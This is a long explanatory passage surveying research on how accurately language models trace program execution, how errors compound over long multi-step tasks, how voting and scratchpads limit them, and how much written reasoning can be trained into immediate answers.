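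The full-size model can answer a CRUXEval question immediately in the usual format, jump straight to the return value in the trace format, write the full trace, or reason in ordinary language. Copet and colleagues compared these four methods before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct results on coding, software and maths problems.

| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
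|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Immediate answer in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Written reasoning | 83.3% | 94.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, full traces were more accurate than ordinary reasoning. The training then improved reasoning by 11 points and left the accuracy of traces and immediate answers almost unchanged. Reasoning also used more tokens, averaging 1,164 per answer against 497 for a trace. It isn't clear how far behind the immediate answers are, because Copet and colleagues also report that the finished model scored 83.4% on CRUXEval without reasoning.

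In its traces on CRUXEval, the model predicted 96.9% of the intermediate states and 96.5% of the next lines exactly, but only 88.0% of the final outputs, because a mistake at one step usually carries through to the end.

### A scratchpad that holds only the current state

A full trace of a long run soon becomes too long for the model to take in. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tried discarding old steps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, on more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions, a method they call Execution Tuning. In one version, the model reads the code and the current state, writes the next state, and then repeats the process with the new state as its only record of the run. Halfway through the summing loop for n = 1,000,000, the scratchpad would hold only n, i, the total so far and the model's place in the code.

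The state needs some information that a full history would otherwise provide. If a loop goes through the letters a, b and a, and the current letter is a, the model can't distinguish the first letter from the third without a history. The researchers therefore also record how many times the loop has gone round.

They tested this on three programs that can run for as long as you like. One follows the Collatz rule: halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and count the steps until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, that takes eight steps (3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). The other two programs run a binary counter and calculate Fibonacci numbers. These are the numbers of inputs that each method got right:

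| Method | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Scratchpad with every variable at every step | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Scratchpad with only the changes | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Scratchpad overwritten at every step | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

The model's longest successful run was on the binary counter, where it made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. That is remarkable for a small model, but the test is narrow because it had only nine inputs and a counter repeats the same few operations. The model also got the second-largest input wrong, though it got the largest right.

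On CRUXEval's short functions, a model that overwrote the program's state at each step scored 73.3%, while one that kept a list of changes scored 79.7%. Most of the difference came from finding a particular character in a string. A model with the history can continue from the last character, but one with only the current state has to count from the beginning every time. Answering immediately scored only 49.3%, even after training for that task.

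Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also trained a version to jump ahead by up to ten lines, as a compromise between tracing every step and answering immediately. At each point it took the jump it was most confident about. On the Collatz program, it still got eight inputs right with only 39% as many steps. On the binary counter, it got just one right. Its predictions included a correct series of jumps for each of the nine counter inputs, but the researchers could find these only by checking against the true states. On CRUXEval, jumping reduced the average number of steps from 8.3 to 2.9 and accuracy from 73.3% to 60.8%. The model's confidence fell as the jumps got longer and less accurate, so it was of some use for judging when to take shorter jumps.

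### Where predictions go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined the Code World Model's mistakes on CRUXEval and HumanEval, another collection of short Python functions. Two kinds of failure stood out. In the first, the trace exceeded the 8,000-token limit before the function finished, which could happen even if every step was correct. This caused 0.8% of answers to fail on CRUXEval and 4.1% on HumanEval, where it accounted for nearly half of the failures.

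The other problem was strings, which made up 46% of the outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers, excluding traces that hit the length limit. Rahmani attributes this to the model processing text as tokens rather than individual characters. For example, "-." is a single token on its own, but the same characters are grouped differently inside "a-.-.b". If a program splits that string at each "-.", the model has no matching token marking where to split.

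Chains of simple functions support this explanation. The model was right every time on chains of five functions that handled numbers, lists or other non-string data, though Rahmani tried only ten examples of each kind. With string functions, accuracy was 75% for chains of two and 25% for chains of five. The model got each string function right about 95% of the time on its own, so its accuracy on chains of five would have been about 79% if errors were independent. Chaining makes each step harder, perhaps because each function passes stranger text to the next.

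Rahmani also tested long runs with a program that shuffles the values of five variables, one shuffle per line, up to 128 times. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 shuffles. The model usually carried out each shuffle correctly, but at some point it wrote down a line that wasn't the next one in the program. Everything after that was wrong, even if each later step followed correctly from the one before. When Rahmani supplied the correct next line each time, the model got 90% of the runs right at 128 shuffles.

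Losing your place in a program and getting a step wrong are different problems, and they may have different remedies. In tests on CRUXEval by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, the model that wrote out the whole history predicted the next line correctly 91.9% of the time, and the one that overwrote its scratchpad did so 99.5% of the time. IDA completely separates keeping your place from carrying out a step. H' chooses the next subquestion and X answers it, so both would need to be reliable.

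Models that reason in ordinary language make a wider range of mistakes. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, gave four reasoning models from 2025 the same 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The models were right between 85% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of input. The researchers read through the failures and sorted them into nine types:

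- **Computation:** getting a sum, conversion or count wrong, such as working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9.
- **Indexing:** picking the wrong item or section of a list or string.
- **Control flow:** taking the wrong branch, or leaving a loop too early or too late.
- **Skipped statements:** missing out lines and jumping ahead to a result.
- **Misreported output:** reaching the right answer and then writing it down wrongly. One model worked out "aaayyyaba" and reported "aaayyyaab".
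- **Misread input:** starting from the wrong string or the wrong length.
- **Built-in functions:** misjudging what one of Python's own functions does.
- **Hallucination:** making up large numbers instead of calculating them, or inventing an error that doesn't happen.
- **Unchecked logic:** continuing from a plausible claim that is false, such as treating 2,639 as a prime number.

Computation errors made up nearly half of the failures on valid inputs. To test whether a calculator would fix them, Abdollahi and colleagues worked out the correct value at the point where the reasoning went wrong, gave it to the model and let it continue. This fixed 58% of the cases. In the rest, the model didn't use the correct value properly, had other mistakes in its reasoning, or made new ones.

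The programs that caused failures had fewer branches and loops, on average, than the others. Like the NetworkX result, this suggests that you can't tell how predictable a program is from how complicated its code looks. For example, a very short program can calculate a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for a piece of text. In one of the failures, Claude 4 Sonnet gave the wrong hash for such a program.

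### Changing the rules of the language

A model may predict a program's outcome correctly because the program looks like thousands of others, without following what it does. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* by changing the language. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small C-like language and gives the model a full set of formal rules for it. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so + subtracts and < means "greater than". In another, they replace the symbols with letters from an ancient Caucasian script.

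Nearly all of the eleven models (all from 2025 or earlier) could match the rules to plain-English descriptions of them, so they could read the notation. But some had trouble following swapped rules. On short programs that people had written, QwQ 32B got 98% of the final values right under the normal rules and 7% under one set of swapped rules. GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 79%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99% to 98%. Unfamiliar letters reduced accuracy much less than swapped symbols did, so the main difficulty was ignoring what + usually means.

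Gemini's advantage didn't last on randomly generated programs with loops and conditions nested several levels deep. It got 69% of these right under the normal rules and 39% under the swapped ones. On a set of programs translated from contest solutions, it scored 94% under the normal rules. The number of steps can't explain the lower score on the random programs, because their typical run had 190 steps, compared with 180 for the translated ones. But their code was about seven times as long and much more deeply nested.

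When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for a complete trace, with the rule and the variables at every step, seven of the eleven models never got one entirely right. The best result was 35%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro on the simplest programs, which typically ran for only 20 steps. The models gave correct final answers far more often than correct traces.

Models also struggled when the answer was short. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open-source coding models only whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke. For each valid program, they made five faulty copies with errors such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it. The models relied on what symbols usually mean, did especially badly when the rules changed, and got worse as the programs became more complex.

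This matters for predicting human verdicts too. PolitiFact's editors put the burden of proof on the speaker, which isn't how people usually decide whether something is true. A model that has read those rules could still predict verdicts using the ordinary meaning of "true".

### Branches, crashes and endless loops

Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions a program makes as it runs, with each pass through a loop and each condition checked counting as one. A loop that checks two conditions on each pass therefore makes six decisions in two passes. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with 28 or more. The overall relationship was weak, however, and accuracy recovered a little between about 6 and 15 decisions. Most of the models were small open ones.

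Gemini 3 Pro was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall as the number of decisions increased. Its correct answers tended to come from runs with more decisions. But it was right more than 99% of the time, so that pattern depends on very few mistakes. CRUXEval's functions may be too easy to show Gemini 3 Pro's limit.

The models did much worse when programs crashed. Spiess and colleagues kept the changed inputs that caused an error and asked the models for the result, using CRUXEval's usual instructions, which don't mention errors. Gemini 3 Pro identified the correct error 49% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 15%. Adding a sentence and an example about errors raised these scores to 98% and 81%. So the models could usually predict a crash, but they tended to assume there would be an ordinary answer unless the instructions suggested otherwise. However, longer instructions that also told GPT-5.2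 to track data types made it predict errors in some programs that ran without any.

Some programs never finish, and no trace, however long, can show that. Copet and colleagues tested the Code World Model on 230 small programs, half of which always stop and half of which can run forever. To get credit for saying that a program can run forever, the model had to name an input that made it do so. It scored 37% when it answered immediately, less than the 50% it would have got by always saying that the program stops. It scored 94% when it reasoned in writing first. In one answer, it worked through several specific inputs and then concluded that the program would stop for every input.

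## How does error grow with the number of steps?

If one mistake is enough to ruin the result, a model that gets 99% of its steps right will usually fail on a task with a hundred steps. Real models can do worse than this because their accuracy often drops as a task goes on, or better because they can repair mistakes.

### The simplest model

If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all t steps right is p^t. Solving p^t = s gives the number of steps after which that chance falls to some level s, t = ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls this number the horizon length and usually sets s to 50%.

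| Step accuracy | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps until success falls to 80% | Chance of 137 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 25% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 87% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

The last column gives the chance of adding the numbers from 1 to 137 without an error. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon ten times as long. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% has this effect but would hardly show up on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete grows quickly. To add a million numbers correctly half the time, a model would have to average only 0.7 errors per million additions.

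### LeCun's argument against language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and choose each one based on the text so far. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this is a fundamental flaw. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he explained that every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If those chances are independent, the probability that the answer stays reasonable falls exponentially with its length. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but stood by the conclusion. He repeated in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

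Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that no error is recoverable.

If each token had a 1% chance of introducing an error the model couldn't recover from, half of all texts would go wrong within about 70 tokens, or a few sentences. The Code World Model's written reasoning on CRUXEval averaged 1,164 tokens and led to the right answer 94% of the time. At a 1% rate of unrecoverable errors, only about one answer in 120,000 would have been right. So either errors are extremely rare or the model recovers from them.

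In Miranda's alternative, a model can go off track and come back. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 10% chance per step of returning, its chance of being on track settles at 10/11, or about 91%. At that point it leaves and returns equally often, so success levels off instead of falling towards zero. Miranda proposes fitting both curves to real success rates, especially for models that work with a checker, such as software that rejects invalid steps in a proof.

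How easily an error can be corrected depends on the task. A writer can correct a bad sentence in the next one, but in the summing loop, a wrong subtotal stays wrong unless the model goes back and fixes it. LeCun's argument is therefore most likely to be right for exact calculations.

### What happens during a long sum

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a running sum that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to the total. If apple is 5, banana is 0, cherry is 7 and grape is −4, the total is 5 after a first turn of "apple, banana" and 8 after a second turn of "cherry, grape".

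In the first experiment, seven open models, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, received one word per turn and were allowed no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of about 95% would produce that failure rate, but the model started well above 95%, so its accuracy fell during the run.

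The two likely causes were that the growing text became harder to use and that the model's earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

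Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1 even when every earlier answer was correct, and it fell further as the researchers added errors to those answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning. It contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

Three larger models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they were still less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text. After a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

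Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show self-conditioning. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. But asking Gemma3 models to think step by step didn't eliminate self-conditioning, so the Qwen3 models' training in reasoning may also have helped.

Self-conditioning may affect more realistic tasks too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and estimated that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These figures are rough because which step of such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

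Error also depends on the kind of step. Models were almost perfect at looking up values and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each separately, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of a total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave the same Qwen3 models a counter that went up by one each turn, and they kept it accurate over lengths at which they fail to keep a running sum. A horizon measured on one kind of step therefore applies only to that kind.

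### How far reasoning extends the horizon

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

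In the simple model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But adding a list of numbers doesn't have to take 2,176 sequential steps, because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore also tested multiplication of two-by-two matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but did much better with it.

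These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later tests use different tasks. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b calculate a cryptographic hash called MD5. Ordinary software did the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 calls to it in the right order and copy four large numbers from each call to the next, and a single wrong digit would make the final hash wrong.

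The model got the hash right in 21 of the 34 runs it finished, or 62%. A step accuracy of 99% would predict only 14%. Another 71 runs produced no hash. Some were test runs that the researchers stopped, but in many the model got stuck in a loop or quit early. Including all 71 lowers the success rate to 20%, so how far the model beat the prediction depends on how many of them count as failures.

Pai and Xian found that the model needed to see its own earlier reasoning. When they removed it between calls, success collapsed, and when they moved the same text into the model's visible messages, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps. Surprisingly, Qwen3 models did well on the running sum even though the researchers deleted the models' reasoning after every turn. Perhaps this is because a running sum needs only the latest total, while the hash also requires the model to keep track of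 where it is in a long procedure.

### Longer procedures

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* tested 15 open models on written procedures that start with two numbers and combine them step by step. A step might be to subtract the second result from the fourth. The models' average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

That is a large drop, but far smaller than p^t predicts. A constant accuracy of 91% per step would give 63% accuracy after 5 steps, but fewer than one right answer in 6,000 after 95. Averaging across models probably explains part of the difference. If one model never errs and another gets 90% of steps right, their average success never falls below 50%, however long the task, even though the second model's success soon approaches zero. Averaging over easy and hard problems has the same effect, so a slow decline in the average doesn't show that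 any particular model recovers from its mistakes.

The share of wrong responses that contained no readable answer, rather than a miscalculated one, rose from 29% on 5-step procedures to 43% on 95-step procedures. The models also stopped early more often. Among the ten models that usually showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% (about four of 5) to 28% (27 of 95). Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but the share of first errors that involved using the wrong earlier result, swapping two numbers or skipping a step rose from 23% to 36%.

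Seven of those ten models reached the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step in 12% to 20% of cases. But once a model had stated a wrong final answer, it almost never corrected it later in the same response.

*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard. In its benchmark, L0-Bench, a model must write out the full execution trace of a Python function and gets no credit unless every line is right. The functions use only basic operations, such as adding two numbers or removing an item from a list. Traces average 13 steps in the shortest group and 246 in the longest.

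All 20 models got worse as the traces got longer. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, produced more than 95% of the shortest traces without an error and 82% of the longest. Again, the decline was slower than it would be with constant accuracy per step, which would turn 95% success over 13 steps into 38% over 246. Some failures, such as misinterpreting the program from the start, may have little to do with length.

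L0-Bench also shows that the growing text can lower accuracy even when all of it is correct and relevant. Llama 3.1 70B got 39% of the longest traces right when given eight worked examples of the same program, but only 23% when given 32, although the text still fit within the model's context limit.

In these studies, as in the paired tests of real programs, longer tasks can differ in more than their number of steps. In the arithmetic procedures, for example, repeated multiplication can produce very large numbers. Among procedures whose values all stayed below 100, accuracy still fell with more steps, from 60% to 34%.

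### How to stop errors from compounding

To limit the growth of errors, Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each addition and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra writing soon used up the space they had for text. Checking hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which often made new mistakes in the process.

Hiding all but the last few turns worked better, and models kept the running sum accurate for longer because they saw fewer of their own errors. This works only if the recent turns contain everything the model needs. A scratchpad that the model overwrites at every step has the same limitation.

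Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further by using a separate model call for every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system chooses each move as follows:

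1. It gives the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.
3. It keeps asking for replies until one answer has three more votes than any other.
4. It accepts that answer and passes the new position to the next call, which sees none of the earlier discussion.

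Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The system would have a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake, whereas without voting it would make about a thousand mistakes. For p = 99%, a lead of three votes would give only a 34% chance of success, but a lead of four would give 99%.

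The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s). It grows much faster if each call has to carry out several steps, because two replies are less likely to agree on all of them.

The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. It called the model at least three times per move, or more than three million times in total. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle almost instantly, but Meyerson and colleagues wanted to show that unreliable steps can add up to a reliable process.

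Their success depended on knowing how to divide up the task. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps, so the model never had to work out what to do. They report promising early results with a version in which models also propose and vote on ways to split a problem, but they tested it only on multiplying large numbers. It is still unknown whether most important problems can be split into such small pieces.

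The system runs every step several times, so it also isn't a fast predictor. In IDA, it could make the slow process more reliable and so provide better training labels, but any remaining mistakes could still pass from one round of training to the next.

### When voting makes things worse

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this condition fails in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The models found most moves easy, but on a few hard ones they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time.

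A model might always get 254 steps of a 255-step task right, but get the remaining step right only 40% of the time. Sampling answers to each step until one leads by three votes lowers the chance of completing the task from 40% to 23%, because the wrong answer to the hard step usually wins. The model's average step accuracy is 99.8%, and if every step had that accuracy, the same voting would make success almost certain.

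Length can matter so little that a model does better on a longer puzzle than on a shorter one. GPT-5.2, a later model than any in the running-sum test, ran at low reasoning effort and voted on each move. It failed every time with 15 pieces on each side, which takes 255 moves, but succeeded 96% of the time with 16, which takes 288. The shorter puzzle happened to contain positions that the model consistently got wrong.

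Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context. If several replies all agree on the next move, the system accepts it. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system uses those predictions to vote on the disputed move. Looking ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved both puzzles every time. The older o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 76% with 13 pieces on each side.

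Different models found different moves hard, so combining several models might also help. Similarly, a vote by a panel of human editors will usually correct one editor's slip, but not a misunderstanding that most of them share.

Voting on complete answers is even less effective, because every step has to be right in the same reply. On L0-Bench, taking the most common of 31 complete traces raised Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy from 63% to 73%. At least one of the 31 was correct 93% of the time, but the system had no way to identify it. In tests of two Qwen models, using more than about 64 votes brought little further improvement.

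### Steps, tokens and hours

In these results on how long models can work reliably, length can mean the number of steps a task requires, the number of tokens a model writes, or the time a person would need to do the task. Accuracy can follow a very different curve for each.

The running sum measures accuracy against steps, but LeCun's argument is about tokens, and accuracy can rise or fall as the number of tokens grows. Extra reasoning tokens let models add far more numbers. But in the Towers of Hanoi, the error rate rose from about one in 1,000 for short replies to about one in ten for replies longer than about 700 tokens. The extra length didn't necessarily cause those errors, since a model that is already having trouble tends to write more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, noting that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an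 80-operation one. A plot of success against the length of the finished run therefore partly measures how often things went wrong during the run.

The best-known measure of task length in human time comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a person and estimates the length at which AI agents succeed half the time. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports a doubling time of about four months for recent models.

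Under the simple model, doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate per step, for example from 0.1% to 0.05%. Sinha and colleagues use this to show how the rapid growth in horizons measured by METR could come from ever smaller gains in step accuracy. But an agent working on software can run its code, see that it fails and try again, so getting better at fixing mistakes can also lengthen its horizon.

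Converting one measure into another is therefore risky. If a person took five seconds to look up and add each number, GPT-5's list of 2,176 would take about three hours. That doesn't mean GPT-5 could do any three-hour job, because most jobs also involve deciding what to do next.

METR's measure also tracks how well an agent does a task when it can use as much reasoning and as many tool calls as it needs. An agent that can reliably complete a five-hour fact-check might still be poor at predicting the verdict immediately. When models had to add a list of numbers in a single turn, those that answered without reasoning never managed more than six numbers, while the best reasoning model could add more than two thousand.

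## How much written reasoning can be trained into an immediate answer?

When it writes no reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. Training can go much further on regular calculations. For example, a very small language model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Training has helped much less on problems that involve search, and the gains often disappear on problems that differ slightly from the training examples.

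### Three minutes of human work

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Ward, Gould and Woodruff (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. The questions covered maths, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and other subjects. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered.

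The researchers estimated how long a person with a calculator, paper and pencil would need for each question. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples from people. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's success rate and found the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

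For GPT-5.5, that time is about three minutes. It has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). METR's horizon for software tasks, where models can reason in writing, doubled about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

Ward and colleagues also measured a question's difficulty by the number of tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. GPT-5.5 gets half of the questions right when they take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure has doubled every 437 days. GPT-5.5 can't necessarily do 1,500 tokens' worth of dependent steps without writing them out, because it may know a shortcut that o3-mini doesn't, and some of the questions test recall of facts. But the researchers consider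 their figures a lower bound, because reasoning models don't usually answer so abruptly.

Three minutes is a hundredth of the five hours that Ought estimated for one careful judgment, the kind of deliberation IDA is meant to replace. If the trend continued, the horizon, at which the model is right only half the time, would reach five hours in nearly seven years, or in three to thirteen years given the uncertainty in the doubling time.

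### More room to compute

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics with an earlier model. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 91% when it could reason first. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, its immediate answers were right about half the time on problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes.

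One of these problems is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. Opus 4.5 got this right (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but it miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

Repeating the problem helps, and so does adding meaningless text. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%. Five copies of the problem had the same effect, as did 300 words of lorem ipsum, a standard dummy text.

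A model runs every token of its input through all of its layers, and the computation at each token can use results from earlier tokens. Filler tokens therefore let the model do more computation in parallel. Unlike written reasoning, they can't extend a chain of steps that each depend on the last.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) supports this explanation. Filler helped on its tasks only when it came after the question, when there was a problem to work on. On questions that required adding two remembered numbers, counting to 50 raised the accuracy of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, from 27% to 36%.

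But filler doesn't help every model or every task. GPT-4.1 gained almost nothing in Greenblatt's tests. Gemini 3 Pro's score on arithmetic rose from 53% to 68% when the problem was repeated, but fell to 32% with filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that filler did nothing for a Qwen3 model on one arithmetic task but helped it count variables. On multiplication, filler made of animal or fruit names reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero, so some kinds of filler apparently change how a model responds as well as giving it more room to compute. Even where filler helped, written reasoning helped much more.

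### Training on the conclusions alone

The simplest way to train reasoning into a model is to let it reason, delete the reasoning and train it on what is left. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, did this with Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. The title borrows the psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). The method has three steps:

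1. Run a slow method several times on each of a large number of questions. Nobody needs to know the right answers.
2. Keep the most common answer, and drop the question if no answer has a majority. If the task is to judge which of two responses is better, swap their order and drop the pair if the winner changes.
3. Train the same model to give the answer that remains when it sees only the question.

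Yu and colleagues tried this with four slow methods. The first rephrases the question before answering it. The second rewrites the question to remove misleading information. The third judges two responses by listing criteria, scoring the responses on each criterion separately and combining the scores. The fourth is ordinary chain of thought.

| Task | Slow method | Before training | With the slow method | After distillation |
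|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | Rephrase the question | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Say how a coin lies after some flips | Rephrase the question | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer trivia questions that contain a biased hint | Remove the hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judge which of two responses people prefer | Score separate criteria | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Solve school maths problems (GSM8K) | Chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

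A distilled model can beat the slow method it learned from because the vote removes many random mistakes before training. Without the vote, the distilled model's accuracy on the last-letter task was 87.5% instead of 98%.

However, more than half of the improvement on last letters came from practising the task rather than from learning the slow method's reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own filtered fast answers, without the slow method, accuracy still rose from 30% to 69.5%. The same training did not improve accuracy on coin flips. The distilled answers to these two tasks averaged 25 and 50 tokens, long enough for a little working. Judging is a clearer success, since the distilled judge wrote only four tokens where the slow method needed about 2,100.

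The failure on maths doesn't prove that maths can't be distilled, because the training set had only 7,461 questions and 43% of its answers were wrong. Another experiment with GSM8K, described below, used more data and got much better results.

### Removing the working a little at a time

Deleting all the reasoning at once leaves the model to work out for itself how to get from the question to the answer. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out its working, then removed the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time. For 23 × 14 = 92 + 230 = 322, the training example would change like this, with every number written backwards to make the calculation easier for the model:

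```
Start:     3 2 × 4 1 =  2 9 + 0 3 2  =  2 2 3
Stage 1:   3 2 × 4 1 =    9 + 0 3 2  =  2 2 3
Stage 2:   3 2 × 4 1 =      + 0 3 2  =  2 2 3
...
Stage 5:   3 2 × 4 1 =            2  =  2 2 3
Stage 6:   3 2 × 4 1 =               =  2 2 3
```

At each stage, the model only has to do slightly more in its head than it did before. Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and was already tiny by the standards of 2024. It got these percentages of products right:

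| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Working written out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For nine-digit numbers, the training eliminated 246 tokens of written working and made the model 11 times as fast. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had earlier trained a model to imitate the internal states of another model that was writing out the working, but this method reached only 10% accuracy on five-digit numbers.

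The gradual method also has a limit. GPT-2 Small still needed some of the written working to multiply 11-digit numbers. With part of the working removed, it got more than 70% of the products right and ran four times as fast as with the full working.

Training was also unstable. Removing eight tokens per pass through the data worked for seven-digit numbers, but removing sixteen didn't. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, yet one learned the task and the other never recovered from a drop in accuracy. Someone training a model this way on human judgments would need enough reliable labels to notice such a failure.

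On GSM8K, gradually removing the written working during training was more successful for Mistral 7B than for Phi-3, another small model. Mistral 7B scored 68% with written working, 51% after the working was removed, and 38% when trained on answers alone, so it kept a little under half of the gain from written working. Phi-3 scored 74%, 31% and 28% under the same conditions, so it kept almost none of the gain.

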